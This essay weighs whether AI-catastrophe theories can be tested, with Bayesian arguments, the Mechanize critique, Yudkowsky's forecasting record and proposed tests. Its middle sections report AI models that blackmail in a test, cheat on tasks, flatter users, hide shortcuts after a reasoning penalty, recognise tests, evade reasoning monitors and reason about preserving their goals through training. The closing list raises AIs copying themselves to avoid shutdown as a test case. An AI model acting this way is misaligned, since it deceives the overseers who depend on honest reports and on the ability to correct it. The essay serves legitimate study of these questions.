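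Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks Barnett misused the idea of falsifiability. In the discussion under MIRI's post, he argued that a theory can be unfalsifiable only relative to another theory that makes the same predictions, and that the other theory is then just as hard to test. Martin Randall disagreed. He argued that if Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the theory that he will never return, but another ordinary day would refute neither that theory nor its opposite. Kokotajlo replied that an ordinary day is still very slight evidence against a return, and that enough such days would be strong evidence.

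Kokotajlo is right about the arithmetic, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide this year. If two theories predict the same observations until the catastrophe, how likely a person thinks each one is until then depends entirely on their initial estimate. Barnett starts with a low probability of catastrophe because of the record of past technologies. Someone who reasons from what humans have done to less intelligent species will start with a much higher one, and nothing that happens in the meantime will bring their estimates closer.

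The AI researcher Alex Turner made a different argument in the same thread. MIRI's researchers seem to have grown more confident over the years. If something they saw raised their confidence, seeing the opposite should have lowered it, so their theory must have made predictions after all.

Suppose a theory implies an 80% chance that some AI will deceive its testers, a rival implies 40%, and a researcher thinks each theory equally likely. Deception would raise the researcher's belief in the first theory to 67%, and its absence would lower it to 25%. The researcher expects deception with probability 60%, so their average belief after the test is 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25% = 50%, the same as before. No one can expect new evidence to move their belief in one direction on average. Anyone who cites a deceptive AI as evidence for the theory must therefore accept that honest AIs would have been evidence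 against it. Turner complained that people sympathetic to MIRI usually deny this.

Barnett's complaint is partly about how people argue. He exempted Kokotajlo from it because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo answered that his views resemble MIRI's but are less extreme. For example, he thinks it is plausible, but not the most likely outcome, that AI will kill literally everyone.

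### Warnings that come too early

In a 2024 essay, Scott Alexander defended people whose warnings keep coming too early. In his example, a patient wants to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that it may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning before doses of 250 and 500 milligrams, and the patient is unharmed both times. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

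The doctor had only said that each dose might be dangerous. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at all of five increasing doses, and a 10% chance for each dose that it is the smallest fatal one. The first dose then carries a 10% risk. After four safe doses, the chance that any of the five is fatal has fallen from 50% to 17%, but all of that risk now comes from the fifth dose. The patient was therefore wrong to become less worried about the next dose, although the drug in general had become less worrying.

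The example applies to AI because each new model is more capable than the last, so the safety of earlier models is limited evidence that the next will be safe. It wouldn't apply to a patient who took the same dose every day.

People who give confident warnings too early should still lose credibility. If a doctor says each of four doses has a 10% chance of being fatal, that estimate implies a 66% chance that all four are safe. If a second doctor says 80%, the implied chance is about one in 600. If we initially think each doctor is as likely to be right as a colleague who puts the risk at 1% per dose, then after four safe doses we should give the first doctor a 41% chance of being right and the second 0.2%. A doctor who says "this might be dangerous" without giving a number can't lose credibility in this way, but nobody can tell whether the warning deserves attention.

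### The Mechanize critique

In their 2025 essay, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu expanded the charge of unfalsifiability into a full reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argued that a theory about what training does to AIs should apply to the AIs people are training now, though they said it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. They found almost no experimental research in the chapter that argues AIs will have unintended goals. The chapter relies instead on a conversation between two imaginary aliens and a story about an imaginary AI company.

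The book's online supplement does list six real cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test, and several companies' models chose to let a person die in a hypothetical scenario. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks. xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". An update made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, and some chatbots encouraged users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts.

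Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat, flatter and admire Hitler, so the cases fit a theory of human drives better. They add that such behaviour is rare. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and they hardly ever catch an AI plotting to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same argument would make every kind act suspicious. A co-worker who brings in cookies might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The comparison is only partly convincing, because we know from long experience that co-workers almost never poison each other, and we have no such record for AIs more capable than people. But if friendly behaviour can never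 count in an AI's favour, there are even fewer ways to show that the theory is wrong.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a commenter called S.K. answers the critique point by point. One version of ChatGPT developed a persona obsessed with spirals, which is hard to explain as a human drive. Grok posed as Hitler after being instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and almost no person would respond to that instruction in that way. S.K. also argues that human drives would not be reassuring anyway, because humans supported the Nazis. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a person with a superintelligence's power would also be dangerous, so the argument for catastrophe doesn't need the AI's goals to be alien.

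This dispute about labels is hard to settle. In an exchange reproduced in *All of 1a3orn's Comments + Replies*, 1a3orn asked people who call language models deeply alien what they would expect to see if the models were not alien. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suggested checking whether the same tasks are hard for models and people, and whether both need similar amounts of data and learn new games at a similar speed. On data the models look alien, since they need thousands of times more text than a child hears. These are real tests of how a system learns and performs, but the argument about catastrophe depends on its goals.

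S.K. has a better reply to the objection that nobody catches AIs plotting. No AI in 2025 could have survived without people or taken over, so even one with hostile goals had little reason to plot. Both theories therefore implied that people would see almost no plots that year, and seeing almost none shouldn't change anyone's mind much. This defence gets weaker as AIs become more capable, because at some point they will have something to gain from plotting.

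Another reader on the Forum questioned whether developers control training as finely as the critique supposes. Training adjusts every connection in a network, but the scoring rule and the procedure for changing the numbers are both simple enough to encode easily in a strand of DNA. Developers have access to every number, but that doesn't help them much if they don't know what each one should be.

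The same reader defended reasoning from logic where experiments aren't yet possible. That is legitimate, as when Szilard reasoned about bombs before anyone had split a uranium atom. But whether training gives an AI the intended goals is a factual question that logic alone can't settle. The computer scientist Boaz Barak suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares would hold the same view even if none of their six cases had happened. If so, by Turner's argument, the cases can't be evidence for it.

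### What models were doing in 2026

Both sides had made general claims about how models would behave, but neither published probabilities for 2026. 1a3orn discusses one statement of the pessimists' view, that AIs will care about "correlates of the training signal in weird and specific ways". Yudkowsky added in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster that many of the problems would not show up until an AI was already dangerous. Barnett and his co-authors expected the familiar problems to continue and developers to reduce them with each version.

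Both sides expected AI agents to cheat sometimes, so cheating alone is poor evidence for either theory. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The large gap between models is more informative, because it suggests that developers can greatly reduce a fault they can see.

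Developers may also hide a warning sign by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The patch mostly taught the model not to mention its shortcuts, whereas Barnett's side expects developers to find faults and fix them. Google did notice the problem, and it gives the episode as a reason for not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

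Test awareness makes good results harder to interpret. Astra had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios. But according to OpenAI's report on the model, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Suppose a model with the intended goals passes a safety test 99% of the time, and one with bad goals that can't recognise the test passes 50% of the time. Starting from even odds, a pass raises the probability that a model has the intended goals to 66%. If a model with bad goals can recognise the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass raises that probability only to 51%. Astra's awareness of tests therefore makes its clean record weaker evidence of the intended goals than it used to be. That awareness doesn't show that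 Astra has bad goals, since a model with the intended goals could also recognise a test.

The most useful results concern generalisation, or whether good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. Barnett's side says that developers get what they train for, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Kutasov and colleagues' *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), from Anthropic, has evidence for both sides. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the training situations were very different from those in the test. Training them directly on cases like the test improved their scores on that test, but not on separate audits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape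 Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

In October 2026 Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions in training will shape future models. This result would also have surprised people who thought AIs would have no lasting goals. It supports the claim that an AI with a goal has a reason to keep it. But the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, so the result doesn't support the claim that an AI's goals will be bad.

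The table gives a rough judgment of how well each finding separates the theories.

| Finding | If training rarely gives an AI the intended goals | If developers can fix faults as they appear | Separates the theories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents sometimes cheat | Expected | Expected | Hardly |
| Some developers' models cheat far less than others | Possible | Expected | Slightly |
| A penalty makes a model hide its shortcuts | Expected | Possible | Slightly |
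| A model shows signs of recognising tests | Expected | Possible | Slightly |
| Ethical advice training improves behaviour in different situations | Somewhat surprising | Expected | Yes |
| Alignment training often changes only narrow behaviour | Expected | Somewhat surprising | Yes |

Together, the last two findings are evidence against both the view that current methods reliably produce good goals and the book's claim that an AI's preferences are almost certain to miss ours "no matter how it was trained". They are consistent with many views in between. Both findings come from AIs that people can still correct, so they don't test Yudkowsky's claim that the worst problems appear later.

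### Yudkowsky's record

If a theory is hard to test, people may judge it by its author's other predictions. In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel published a critical list of Yudkowsky's past forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to lead to human extinction by default. Around 2001 he thought his small institute might build a superhuman AI by about 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected that a small team could build an AI that would rapidly improve itself to superintelligence without much computing power.

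The first two forecasts failed. The third looks poor so far, since the most capable AIs have come from large companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way.

Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he later disowned much of his early work. A list of his mistakes is also not a fair sample of his predictions. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without studying human games, he argued that simple general methods had gone further than even he had expected, and much further than Hanson had expected. He was also among the first people to take superintelligence seriously as a danger. Kokotajlo finds it frustrating that many people who once denied that superintelligence was coming now accept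 that it is, but dismiss the rest of MIRI's theory as unfalsifiable.

Duncan Sabien, who has worked for MIRI, says MIRI's core predictions about models at the current level are coming true, including deception, hacking and "brittle proxies" (measures of success that stop working when an AI pursues them too hard). Some of this was already known. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay cites a 1998 experiment that trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The researchers rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. MIRI deserves credit for arguing that this problem would matter in far more capable systems, but not for discovering it.

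Some correct predictions could not have been proved wrong. Martin Randall drew several claims from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence* about what an AI could do, such as earn money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Randall thinks these claims have aged very well. But the essay gave no dates, so charmless chatbots in 2025 would not have counted against it.

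The clearest test came from a disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. In late 2021 they struggled to find events to bet on, because both expected existing trends to continue for the next few years. They settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

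The result was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so someone who had trusted them equally on the pace of AI should now favor Yudkowsky's view by about two to one. But Yudkowsky may also have thought the result unlikely, so he was mainly less surprised than Christiano. In a reply, Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes a comment that calls the bet weak and unrelated to the risk of extinction. "Unrelated" is a slight overstatement, since faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, but the result is not evidence about what a superintelligence would want.

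In 2022 Yudkowsky also criticised Metaculus forecasters for repeatedly moving their dates for advanced AI earlier, and claimed credit for having foreseen another such move. Jotto999 (2022) objected to such boasts in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Verbal remarks are hard to score, and hindsight makes them look better than they were, which is a reason to give Yudkowsky's record little weight in either direction. His failed dates are good evidence that he was overconfident about timing when he was young, but an argument about how training shapes goals has to be judged on other evidence.

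### Predictions that would separate the theories

A useful interim prediction has to come with probabilities from both sides before anyone knows the result. It also has to concern something people could observe while they can still act on it. The disputes above suggest five:

- **Generalisation in stronger models.** If good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations more reliably as models become more capable, with no change in how developers train them, that would count heavily against Yudkowsky and Soares. If it carries over less reliably, that would count against Barnett and his co-authors.
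- **Behaviour outside recognised tests.** Researchers could compare what a model does when it thinks it is being tested with what it does when it thinks it isn't. A large gap that grows with ability would suggest that the model is hiding its goals.
- **Faults that return.** If developers train a fault out of one model and it comes back in a less visible form in later ones, fixing problems version by version is working less well than it seems.
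- **Refusing a real opportunity.** A model might be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down, and believe that nobody would notice. If such models consistently decline, the defence that AIs behave well only because they can't win would no longer explain it.
- **Fast growth without disaster.** Several years in which the world economy grew by about 19% a year, with people still in control, would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation of ordinary growth followed by sudden death.
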